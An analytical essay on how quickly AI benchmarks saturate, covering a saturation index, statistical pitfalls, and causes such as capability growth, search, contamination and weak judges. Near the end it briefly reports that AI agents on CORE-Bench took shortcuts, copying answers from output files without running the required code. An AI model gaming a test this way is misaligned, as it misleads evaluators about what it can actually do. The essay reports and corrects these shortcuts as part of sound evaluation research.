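At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Akhtar and colleagues presented a study that replaces fixed thresholds with a statistical measure. They started with 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers had published since January 2022. They kept those that were text-only, appeared in at least five reports, and had a clear scoring rule and a current leaderboard. They then added some from highly cited papers and searched for others to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English.

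The final 60 benchmarks were between one month and nine and a half years old. They include SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions, SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam, but not HotpotQA or BrowseComp.

For each benchmark, the index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅. It first estimates the standard error of the gap between them:

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m )

It then divides the gap by this standard error and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

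R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

If the five models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the standard error, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" when S is at least 0.7 and "very high" when it is at least 0.9.

In the ordinary formula for a standard error, m is n, the number of items, but Akhtar and colleagues use √n. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they feared that with the ordinary formula, the largest would almost never count as saturated.

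This choice matters a great deal, as MATH-500 shows. It consists of 500 competition mathematics problems, on which OpenAI's o3 scored 99.2 percent and the fifth-best model, Claude Opus 4, scored 98.2. With m = √500 = 22.4,

SE = √( (0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018) / 22.4 ) = 0.034

R = 0.010 / 0.034 = 0.30

S = exp(−0.30²) = 0.92

With m = 500, the standard error falls to 0.0072, R rises to 1.40 and S is 0.14. The same five scores therefore give very high or low saturation, depending on m.

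Neither label is quite right by the usual statistical standard. The gap between the first and fifth models on MATH-500 is 1.40 standard errors, less than the 1.96 needed to make chance an unlikely explanation, so the benchmark cannot reliably separate them. A gap of 1.96 standard errors corresponds to an S of only 0.02, so with ordinary standard errors, a benchmark can fail to separate its five best models and still have an index that the study labels "low".

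The table compares the index with the gap in ordinary standard errors. The first five rows use the study's figures. The last two apply its formula to SQuAD 2.0's final leaderboard and to BrowseComp's five best single-agent scores reported by September 2026, which range from 88.0 (Claude Mythos 5) to 91.5 (GPT-6 Astra).

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Index S | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
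|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 8,862 | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.7 |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 3.5 | 0.79 | 2.9 |

The index puts the benchmarks in a sensible order, but its "high" category is broad. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, counts as highly saturated although its first and fifth models are 2.9 standard errors apart. BrowseComp would also count as highly saturated, although only its top four systems are too close to rank.

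The index also depends on the number of items because of how it is calculated. Suppose the five best models on each of two benchmarks score around 90 percent, with 4 points between first and fifth. The index would be about 0.82 for a benchmark with 500 items and about 0.41 for one with 10,000. Akhtar and colleagues report that larger benchmarks tend to be less saturated, but part of that finding comes from the formula and would appear even if size had no influence on how fast models improve.

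The formula uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so the best model reaches it by definition. LiveBench, whose creators regularly add new questions to limit contamination, has an index of 0.99 even though its top scores are only about 79 percent. The researchers describe this as stagnation.

### Nearly half, by a movable standard

By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The index rates a benchmark as highly saturated when its five best models score close together, so the count includes some, like LiveBench, that have stagnated rather than saturated.

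The count also depends on the choice of √n. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index with ordinary standard errors, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18 percent stayed in the same category out of five. A smaller standard error can only lower the index, so the number of highly saturated benchmarks could only have fallen from 29. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the headline figure that nearly half of the benchmarks are highly saturated.

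Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 percent were highly saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. The average index rose from 0.51 in the youngest group to 0.52 in the middle group and 0.60 in the oldest.

The difference between young and old benchmarks is not statistically significant. The percentages are consistent with 9 of 21 young benchmarks and 12 of 22 old ones being saturated, which would give the 11.6-point difference a standard error of about 15 points. Akhtar and colleagues also fitted a regression on many properties at once, including answer format and whether the test set is private. Age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation in that regression.

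It is odd that the oldest benchmarks were not far more saturated. If benchmarks saturated at a steady rate, and 42.9 percent had done so at an average age of one year, then after seven years the share would be

1 − (1 − 0.429)⁷ = 0.98

The observed share was barely more than half. Newer benchmarks may be saturating faster than the old ones did, as the claim of shrinking lifespans predicts. Another possible explanation is that some benchmarks remain unsaturated for years, and Akhtar and colleagues name BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, as an example. The old benchmarks in the sample may also be unusually durable, because a benchmark that saturated in 2020 was less likely to appear in five developers' reports after 2022.

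Saturation by this index can also reverse, because one new model that scores well above the rest widens the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models. Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, as a benchmark where a breakthrough can end stagnation.

To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know when each of the 60 benchmarks saturated. The study recorded only whether each had saturated as of a single date.

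### Why the newest benchmarks always look short-lived

Grouping saturated benchmarks by year of release and comparing their average lifespans makes recent benchmarks look short-lived even if lifespans have not changed. Having a saturation date for every benchmark would not fix this.

Imagine that researchers release three benchmarks at the end of every year, and that one always lasts one year, another three years and the third five years. The true average is three years for every group. Someone who does the calculation at the end of 2026 would get these results:

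| Released at the end of | Years since release | Lifespans that have ended | Average of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 1, 3 and 5 years | 3 years |
| 2022 | 4 | 1 and 3 years | 2 years |
| 2025 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |

The longer-lived benchmarks from 2022 and 2025 are still in use and have no lifespan to include yet, which makes the average seem to have fallen from three years to one. This problem, called right-censoring, also affects the list of Korean benchmarks and any other comparison that leaves out benchmarks that have not saturated.

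The date a dataset ends affects counts of abandoned benchmarks. Ott and colleagues found that the number of benchmarks with no further results was highest in 2021, but their data ended in mid-2022. They note that this cutoff probably explains part of the peak, because some of those benchmarks may not have had a new result yet.

The simplest remedy is to choose a fixed period and compare the share of each year's benchmarks that saturated within it. In the imaginary example, a third of each group saturated within one year, so the comparison correctly shows no change. Of the 2018 and 2022 groups, two thirds of each saturated within three years. The 2025 group must be left out of the three-year comparison until the end of 2028, when all of its benchmarks will have had three years to saturate.

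This wastes some information, because a benchmark that has gone two years without saturating has a lifespan of at least two years. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival times, includes such cases. For each age, it takes only the benchmarks that reached that age without saturating and calculates what fraction of them saturate at that age.

In the example, all nine benchmarks reach one year of age and three saturate then, which leaves 2/3 unsaturated. Four benchmarks, two from 2018 and two from 2022, reach three years without saturating earlier. Two of them saturate then, which leaves 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Only one benchmark reaches five years, and it saturates then. The method therefore estimates that a third of benchmarks last one year, a third three years and a third five years, which is exactly right.

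This pools all the years together. To test whether lifespans have changed, researchers would estimate separate curves for older and newer benchmarks and compare them only over ages that both groups have reached. They would also have to apply the same criterion to both groups and choose the benchmarks without knowing how long they lasted.

### Whether lifespans have become shorter

The long-run fall in benchmark lifespans from decades to years probably still holds after correcting for right-censoring. Models passed the human baseline on SQuAD 1.1, SQuAD 2.0 and GLUE, or saturated them, within three years. If Kiela and colleagues are right that models used to need decades, very few older benchmarks would have been passed or saturated that quickly. Right-censoring cannot have produced this difference, because the comparison covers a fixed period. However, Kiela and colleagues looked at popular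 benchmarks, which may have attracted more effort, so performance on them may have improved faster than on most.

The evidence for a further decline since 2018 is thin. Among the eight rows in the table of dates, only SimpleQA with search and BrowseComp clearly reached 90 percent within about a year. Both are among the four newer rows. But if the period of release made no difference, the chance that both would fall there is

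C(4, 2) / C(8, 2) = 6 / 28 ≈ 0.21

That is far too high to rule out luck. SQuAD 2.0 also came close to being a third case, since its best F1 was already about 89.5 after nine months. The evidence is weaker still because the rows are neither independent nor a random sample.

Models took 31 months to reach 80 percent on MMLU but only 15 on GPQA Diamond, although its questions are harder, which suggests that benchmark lifespans are getting shorter. Right-censoring does not affect this comparison if the question is whether a model reached 80 percent within two years, because both benchmarks had that much time. But this is only one pair, and a different pair could support the opposite conclusion. Models saturated GLUE within a year of its release in 2018, while Humanity's Last Exam still separated the best models after 21 months.

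Very short lifespans are therefore not new, but they may have become more common. In the study by Akhtar and colleagues, about 43 percent of benchmarks from the past two years were already highly saturated by the study's generous standard. To tell whether lifespans have shortened, one would also need the share of benchmarks from, for example, 2017 and 2018 that had reached the same level of saturation by the end of 2018. If that share was 20 percent, lifespans have become much shorter, and if it was 40 percent, they have hardly changed. Old leaderboards with dated entries, like those for SQuAD and HotpotQA, contain the scores for this calculation, but a fair test would also have to include the benchmarks of those years that few people remember.

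## Why benchmarks are used up quickly

The dates show that many benchmarks last only a year or two, but they don't clearly show whether benchmarks lasted longer in 2018. A cause that already existed in 2018 can explain why benchmarks are used up quickly, but it can explain a shorter lifespan now only if it has become stronger.

### How long the climb takes

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, gives each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty. In its simplest form, a model answers an item correctly with probability

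P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the model is right half the time. It is right 90 percent of the time when its ability is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197 units above the difficulty, and 10 percent of the time when it is 2.197 units below. If all the items are equally difficult, the score therefore rises from 10 to 90 percent as ability grows by 4.39 units.

At illustrative growth rates of 1.5 and 4 units a year, the climb takes 2.9 and 1.1 years respectively. The time depends only on the rate of growth and the width of the climb, not on how capable models already are. If ability grows steadily, each new benchmark of the same design lasts as long as the previous one, even when growth is fast and lifespans are short.

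The curve also explains why scores on a benchmark can stay low for a long time and then rise quickly. Going from 1 to 10 percent takes 2.4 units, slightly more than going from 25 to 75 percent, so a lot of early progress hardly shows in the score.

### The pace of capability

Epoch AI's capabilities index, or ECI, combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI found that the best score among models without extended reasoning rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, the best score has risen by 14 points a year. No one has published a conversion from ECI points to the units of the logistic model, but by the ratio of the two rates, a rise that took 28 months at the old pace would take 12 at the new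 one.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability and checking how well each predicted the results of later models. On three measures (the index, the length of task that models can complete half the time, and a combination of mathematics tests), a pair of straight lines did best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth, WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, so other skills may not have accelerated as much.

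Explaining the quick saturation of benchmarks by the index's rapid rise is partly circular, because the index is built from benchmark scores. The index would also rise if developers simply got better at doing well on tests.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a measure of the company's models that doesn't rely on questions, their pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell at a rate of about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and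 about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next piece of text grew at a rate of about 2 percent a year before February 2026 and 17 percent a year afterwards.

This does not mean that benchmarks now saturate seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes a similar curve for Anthropic, points out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. The loss can therefore miss large improvements. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that in the early part of OpenAI's curve, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 is a far better model.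 It also notes that there was little test data and that a change in how the models split up text may be a problem.

The break may also be specific to one company. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If gw is right, some of the recent speed comes from OpenAI catching up and will not last.

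Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that neither the ECI nor a similar index called MCI shows the same break. METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use extra output.

The break came too late to explain the cases in the previous sections. Models with search had reached SimpleQA's ceiling by autumn 2025, and the best score on BrowseComp rose from 51.5 to 77.9 percent between April and December of that year. Both happened while OpenAI's pretraining loss was still falling slowly. The acceleration could make benchmarks released in 2026 saturate sooner, but the earlier gains must have come mostly from reasoning, search and later stages of training.

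A third estimate comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that, on well-defined tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Outsiders would find it hard to check because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

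In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread started in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, and that Anthropic then caught up. A benchmark's lifespan depends on the best models from any company. If nostalgebraist is right, the frontier sped up by a factor of about two, not the four you would get by multiplying the two accelerations together.

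The best current estimate is that AI capability has grown roughly twice as fast since late 2024 as in the year and a half before, at least on tasks with checkable answers. That would halve the lifespan of otherwise identical benchmarks.

### One model for every test

Developers used to build or train systems for a particular benchmark, and its scores stood still if nobody worked on it. Microsoft built r-net+ for SQuAD, for example, and the leading systems on HotpotQA were trained on HotpotQA. Developers now release general models that can attempt any text benchmark as soon as the models are released, so scores can rise on tests their developers never considered.

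New records on the index are also frequent. In Epoch AI's data, 13 reasoning models each set one between September 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven and a half weeks, and each model brought a new attempt at every benchmark in use.

Ho and colleagues were able to place many different benchmarks on a single scale, which supports this account because the method works well only if models that do better on one test tend to do better on others. The study of 60 benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues adds indirect support. After allowing for age, it found no significant association between saturation and either citations (correlation 0.22) or appearances in developers' reports (0.05). If progress required teams to work on each benchmark separately, the popular ones should have saturated sooner. However, the sample contains few benchmarks that everybody ignored, since those taken from developers'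 reports had to appear in at least five.

General models are not entirely new. BERT needed only some further training for each task, and it raised scores on SQuAD 2.0 and HotpotQA within months of its release in 2018. Newer models don't need that extra training, which took each team some work but probably not years. The generality of models therefore better explains why so many benchmarks saturate at around the same time than why any one saturates sooner than SQuAD 2.0 did.

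### Questions chosen because models failed them

HotpotQA, SimpleQA, BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam all used existing models to screen out easy questions. This lowers initial scores, but it may also leave questions that are all about equally hard, just beyond what models could do when the benchmark was made. Models would then learn to answer most of them at about the same time.

The logistic model shows how much a spread in item difficulty could matter. Suppose a benchmark has three equal groups of items, with difficulties of −3, 0 and 3. The average score reaches 10 percent at an ability of −3.94 and 90 percent at 3.94, so the climb takes 7.9 units instead of the 4.39 it takes when all items are equally difficult. The benchmark would last two years instead of 1.1 at the illustrative rate of 4 units a year, and 5.3 years instead of 2.9 at 1.5 units a year.

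Designers have a good reason to bunch the difficulties anyway. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents a formal model in which an item is most useful for comparing the best models when its difficulty matches their ability. They all get much easier items right and much harder items wrong. The logistic model gives the same result. In it, an item's statistical information is P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct answer. An item at the frontier has an information value of 0.25. A year later, it retains 60 percent of that value if ability has grown by 1.5 units, but only 7 percent if ability has grown by 4.

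A wide spread of difficulties therefore makes a benchmark last longer but rank models less precisely at any one time. When scores are halfway through their rise, the benchmark with three groups would need about five times as many items to separate two similar models by their percentage scores alone. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing an item rises ever more steeply with its difficulty, because few people can write questions that the best models fail. They add that whoever pays for a benchmark receives only part of the benefit, so too little money goes into good ones. They derive all of this from their assumptions and don't test it against the histories of actual benchmarks.

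Filtering removes the easy questions but leaves in the extremely hard ones, so it doesn't by itself make the questions similar in difficulty. Whether the remaining questions are just beyond what current models can answer depends on how people write them, and writers have different incentives. Someone who is paid for each accepted question has little reason to keep making it harder once the models fail it. Humanity's Last Exam paid for its best questions in this way. But an expert who submits the hardest problem they know may contribute one that stays unsolved for years.

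Filtered benchmarks have also lasted for different lengths of time. Scores on BrowseComp reached 90 percent within a year, while Humanity's Last Exam still separated the best models after 21 months, even though its filter was at least as strict. Filtering dates back to at least 2018, when HotpotQA filtered its questions. It may have become more common, since new benchmarks would otherwise start with high scores, but nobody seems to have measured the spread of question difficulty in old and new benchmarks. Item selection is therefore a plausible cause with little direct evidence.

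### Search and reasoning at test time

A benchmark's creators test it on the systems that exist when they write it. If developers later give systems a new way of working, scores can jump instead of climbing gradually as in the logistic model.

Search is the clearest example. On SimpleQA, one DeepSeek model scored 28.0 percent from memory, and a closely related one scored 97.1 percent with search. In the logistic model, that is a difference of about 4.5 units, so adding one tool raised the score by more than an increase from 10 to 90 percent.

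Reasoning before answering had a smaller effect, but on many more tests. In September 2024, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models started about 4.7 points above the line for other models. That jump equaled roughly nine months of progress at the earlier pace, and growth was also faster afterward. Epoch AI warns that several other changes came at about the same time, including longer answers and more reinforcement learning, so these gains can't all be credited to reasoning.

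Giving models a tool turns a benchmark into a different one without using up the original. SimpleQA without search still separated the best models when SimpleQA with search no longer did. But this only helps evaluators who are interested in what models can do without the tool. Those who want to know whether a model will answer correctly in practice need the version with search, which is already saturated.

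Both jumps happened after 2023, so they could have shortened benchmarks' lifespans, but each can happen only once. Newer benchmarks like BrowseComp were designed for models that can search and reason, so they will not lose their usefulness in the same way unless developers find another method that the benchmarks' creators did not expect. Running several agents at once may be such a method, although it added only about 5 points to Claude Mythos 5's score on BrowseComp.

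### Training for the format

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. Most benchmarks meet this condition because they use fixed answer keys, which make them easy to score. A developer can therefore write thousands of questions in the style of a benchmark, reward the model for each correct answer, and raise its benchmark score without training on the benchmark's own questions.

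The acceleration that Epoch AI found fits this explanation. Progress sped up in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to verify and developers have deliberately tried to improve performance. It did not visibly speed up on WeirdML V2, whose unusual limits had not been a focus of training. The evidence is thin because WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too little to detect anything but a large change. METR's assessment of Anthropic is also limited, since much of its evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

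BrowseComp is another example. When it was released, an agent that OpenAI had trained to search already did far better on it than a general model with a browser.

It is less clear that such training makes the scores misleading. A model that has practised thousands of hard searches may have become good at searching. Miller and colleagues wrote new test sets for SQuAD programs and found that the programs had learned a real skill from practice, though a narrower one than the benchmark's name suggested. If that is typical, training for the format shortens a benchmark's life mostly by making models better at the specific tasks it contains.

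### Contamination

If a benchmark's questions and answers are on the web, they may end up in a model's training data, and the model may then repeat an answer it could not have worked out. Esposito and Zhang's formula accounts for this by multiplying an item's value for comparing models by (1 − z), where z ranges from 0 for an item that no developer or model has been exposed to, to 1 for one that is completely compromised.

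Contamination can badly distort a comparison between a model that has seen the answers and one that has not, but it shortens a benchmark's lifespan less than one might expect. Suppose models have memorised a fifth of the items and answer all of those correctly. To score 90 percent overall, a model needs 87.5 percent on the rest. In the logistic model, this lowers the ability required by only a quarter of a unit, so the benchmark saturates about two months sooner if ability grows by 1.5 units a year, or three weeks sooner if it grows by 4. Even if half the items had leaked, the requirement would fall by 0.8 units, or six and a half months of progress at the slower rate. For contamination to be the main reason that a benchmark saturates, models would have to have memorised most of it.

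Akhtar and colleagues compared saturation in 52 public benchmarks and 8 private ones, whose questions are kept secret, and found no meaningful difference. They conclude that hiding the test data does not prevent saturation.

The study included only 8 private benchmarks, too few to support such a strong conclusion. About half of the sample was highly saturated. If that was also the true rate for both private and public benchmarks, the difference between their rates would have a standard error of about 19 percentage points. Private benchmarks would have to be highly saturated roughly 37 points less often for the study to detect the difference reliably, so it would have missed a moderate benefit from secrecy.

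Still, secrecy probably does not help for long. SQuAD's test set was secret, but programs passed the human baseline because they could learn from tens of thousands of public questions of the same kind. Keeping questions secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still learn what kind of question to expect.

Contamination is clearer in some cases than the average suggests. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI report on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of the SWE-bench software bugs. According to the report, scores increasingly reflected how much of the relevant code a model had seen in training, and some tests rejected working solutions.

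### Which design choices made a difference

Akhtar and colleagues tested several other features recommended for making benchmarks last, and mostly found no evidence that they help. Several of these results are hard to interpret because older benchmarks are somewhat more saturated, and benchmarks with different features often differ in age.

| Feature | Number of benchmarks | Result |
|---|---|---|
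| Answer format | 28 closed, 31 open | No meaningful difference; similar ages |
| Question templates | 14 with, 46 without | No significant difference; similar ages |
| Language | 44 English only, 16 multilingual | Multilingual less saturated, but 16 months younger on average |
| Known quality problems | 40 with, 20 without | Those with problems more saturated, but 21 months older on average |
| Who made the questions | 24 experts, 18 crowd workers, 13 people and programs, 5 programs only | Expert benchmarks less saturated at comparable ages |

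"Closed" formats include multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, while open formats require the model to write its own answer. The result on format suggests that turning a multiple-choice test into a written one will not by itself add much to its life, though open answers may still be harder to game, as many people expect.

The abstract states that expert curation makes benchmarks more resilient, but the main text says only that it "may improve robustness", because the groups of benchmarks differ significantly in age. The named examples, ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, are also unusual and may have lasted for reasons other than who wrote them. If the effect is real, experts probably help by writing harder questions of more varied difficulty, which is the same mechanism as in the logistic model.

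The remaining factors, age and number of items, are the study's most consistent predictors. Part of the effect of size comes from the way the index is calculated. Age is harder to interpret because, as a benchmark gets older, models improve, developers practise on similar questions, and answers leak. Akhtar and colleagues favour repeated exposure as the explanation, but say that their analysis does not identify the cause. General progress in models would produce the same pattern without any exposure to the benchmark.

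### Wrong answer keys and weak judges

Faulty reference answers lower a benchmark's ceiling, but in the logistic model this makes the benchmark saturate only slightly sooner. If a fifth of the answers are wrong and the ceiling is 80 percent, going from 10 percent to nine-tenths of the ceiling takes 4.14 units, compared with 4.39 without errors.

Errors in the answer key make it harder for a benchmark to separate models near the top. Take two models that are 2 and 2.5 units above the difficulty of a 500-item test. With a perfect answer key, they score 88.1 and 92.4 percent, a gap of 2.3 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. If faulty items cap scores at 80 percent, the models score 70.5 and 73.9 percent, and the gap is only 1.2 standard errors. The test would then need about 3.6 times as many items to separate them equally well. Comparing the two models item by item would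 recover most of the lost precision, because neither gets credit on the faulty items.

LLM judges can create a similar limit, as Ballon and colleagues (2026) state in their title, *Benchmarks saturate when the model gets smarter than the judge*. A judge that cannot follow a correct answer may reject it, particularly if the answer is in a different form from the reference. Suppose one model is right 96 percent of the time and a better one 99 percent. If the judge rejects 6 percent of the first model's correct answers and 9 percent of the better model's, because they are harder to follow, both models score about 90 percent. The benchmark appears saturated, although the better model makes only a quarter as many mistakes.

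Grading errors by the judge are probably most serious for long derivations and proofs. On SimpleQA, the judge only has to recognise a name or a date, and it rarely makes a mistake. Switching to a better judge may allow the same benchmark to separate models again, whereas correcting a wrong answer key requires people to check it.

Older benchmarks had scoring errors too. HotpotQA and Natural Questions had many faulty or incomplete reference answers from the start, and exact match, the scoring rule that LLM judges replaced, was less accurate than most of those judges. Scoring errors help explain why benchmarks stop being useful before models reach 100 percent, but they would explain shorter lifespans only if newer benchmarks had more of them. That may be true of Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions are very hard to check, but SimpleQA has fewer errors than the older benchmarks it was meant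 to replace.

### Fast in 2018 too

The causes of saturation that have clearly changed since 2018 are reasoning, search, large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and the faster growth on capability indices that came with them. All of these changes should shorten benchmark lifespans. If their effects are as large as they seem, scores should rise faster on recent benchmarks than they did on older ones.

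For a rough comparison, the last column of this table uses the logistic model to convert the rise in the best score into units of ability per year. The conversion treats F1 as if it were the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Period | Best score | Units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA with distractors (F1) | October 2018 to December 2019 | 59.0 to 82.2 | 1.0 |
| HotpotQA, all of Wikipedia (F1) | October 2018 to December 2019 | 34.4 to 73.0 | 1.4 |
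| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | June 2018 to March 2019 | 66.3 to 89.5 | 2.0 |
| BrowseComp | April 2025 to April 2026 | 51.5 to 90.1 | 2.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam without tools | January 2025 to April 2026 | 8.0 to 56.8 | 2.2 |

Scores on the two recent benchmarks rose faster than on HotpotQA but hardly faster than on SQuAD 2.0. The units are not strictly comparable, because the same growth in ability raises scores more slowly on a benchmark with a wide spread of difficulties. Faulty answers also affect the rates by lowering the highest score a model can be expected to reach. If that ceiling were 80 percent for Humanity's Last Exam, its rate would be 2.5. Still, these rates do not show the large difference one would expect if lifespans had collapsed.

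The likely reason is that AI progress also jumped in 2018. BERT improved reading comprehension roughly as much as reasoning and search later improved performance on harder questions, so a benchmark released just before BERT was soon saturated. Epoch AI's current trends begin with GPT-4 in 2023, so they show that progress sped up compared with 2023 and 2024, but not that it is faster than when BERT arrived. The evidence that benchmark lifespans have shortened since 2023 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they have shortened since 2018. It is strongest for mathematics and programming tests and for questions that a model can look up. There is little evidence of shortening for questions that a model has to answer from memory.

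## Measuring progress once the scores are near the ceiling

People still report a benchmark's scores after it has saturated, and those scores can mislead readers. Suppose five models with a true accuracy of 95 percent each take a 500-item test. If their errors are independent, chance alone will put the best score about 2.3 points above the worst on average. Readers would see a clear ranking, but another 500 questions would probably produce a different one.

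Some real rankings are almost as tight. Stanford HAI reports that as little as 3 percentage points separate the top 15 models on tests of tax, mortgage, finance and legal work. Having people vote doesn't avoid the problem. On the Arena leaderboard, where voters choose between two models' answers, there is no 100 percent to reach. Yet in March 2026 the best models from four companies lay within 25 points of each other on its Elo scale, which works like chess ratings. Anthropic's model led with 1,503 points and OpenAI's had 1,481. On such a scale, the leader's expected share of wins against OpenAI's model is

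1 / (1 + 10^(−22/400)) ≈ 0.53

With enough votes, a lead like that can be statistically solid, but few users would notice the difference.

Steady progress can also look like a slowdown. If each new model makes half as many mistakes as the last, scores might go from 84 to 92, 96, 98 and 99 percent. The gains shrink from 8 points to 1, although the proportional reduction in errors is the same each time. In a job with 20 steps that all have to be right, going from 98 to 99 percent accuracy on each step raises the chance of finishing without a mistake from 67 to 82 percent, if errors are independent.

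A model that scores 99 percent makes half as many errors as one that scores 98. A chart of error rates would show this better than a chart of scores, but the test must be large and have accurate reference answers. On 500 items, the difference between the two models is only 1.3 standard errors, and it takes about 1,130 items to make chance an unlikely explanation. Wrong reference answers also hide the improvement. If 3 percent of them are wrong, the two models score 95.1 and 96.0 percent, and the apparent error rate falls by a fifth instead of a half. This is why the cleaned "platinum" benchmarks are useful for testing reliability even when they can't rank the best models.

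Sometimes developers stop reporting scores on an old test, and the series ends. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* gives the example of Sarvam-105B, which scores 90.6 percent on MMLU and 98.6 on MATH-500. The developers of the four frontier models in the comparison report neither test, so readers cannot use those scores to measure the gap. The gap is large on tests that both sides report. Sarvam-105B scores 78.7 percent on GPQA Diamond against 94.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 11.2 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools against 64.7 for Claude Opus 5. Developers could prevent such breaks fairly cheaply by continuing to run a few old tests on new models.

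### Why researchers still use HotpotQA and Natural Questions

Much of the recent work on HotpotQA and Natural Questions concerns small models and search methods, and the old benchmarks can often still measure progress in those areas. For example, the small-model search agents that Shao and colleagues tested averaged below 40 F1.

HotpotQA can still detect differences between search methods when researchers keep the model fixed and change how it finds passages. Using Gemini 3 Flash, Jenkins and colleagues got exact-match scores of 67.8 from one agent and 63.1 from another on 1,000 questions, a gap of 2.2 standard errors. Exact-match scoring distorts this comparison less than it distorts a ranking of models, because the same model tends to phrase its answers the same way whichever method found the passages.

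Comparing search methods by a model's benchmark score is only sound if the answers depend on the search. Researchers can check this by running the model once with no passages and once with exactly the right ones. Suppose it scores 35 percent without passages and 75 percent with the right ones. A search method that raises the score to 55 percent has achieved half the possible gain. If a newer model scores 65 percent without passages and still 75 percent with the right ones, search can add only 10 points. The benchmark is then no longer useful for comparing search methods, even though scores are still well below 100 percent.

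Comparing a new method with a score from someone else's paper is rarely sound, because differences in set-up explain most of the spread in HotpotQA's published scores. A gain on a small model may also not carry over to a frontier model, which may already search well without help.

### CORE-Bench after it was solved

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper by running its code. In the hardest version, the agent gets the code and data, and has to install the software the code needs, run the code, and answer questions about the output. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard (2025)* lists scores of 33.3 percent for GPT-4.1 and 26.7 percent for GPT-5 on the 45 tasks. Both models used CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps.

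The researcher Nicholas Carlini then tried Claude Opus 4.5 in another scaffold, Anthropic's Claude Code, and it did far better. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the leaderboard's team spent three days checking the result and fixing some grading errors, then declared the benchmark solved.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) kept the saturated benchmark and looked at what else it could measure, where the usual next step would have been a harder one. They first read the agents' logs, using a language model to flag suspicious steps. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as answers that an agent could copy from an output file without running anything. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to encounter them. The corrected version has 39 tasks. The best agent solved all of them, and several others missed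 just one.

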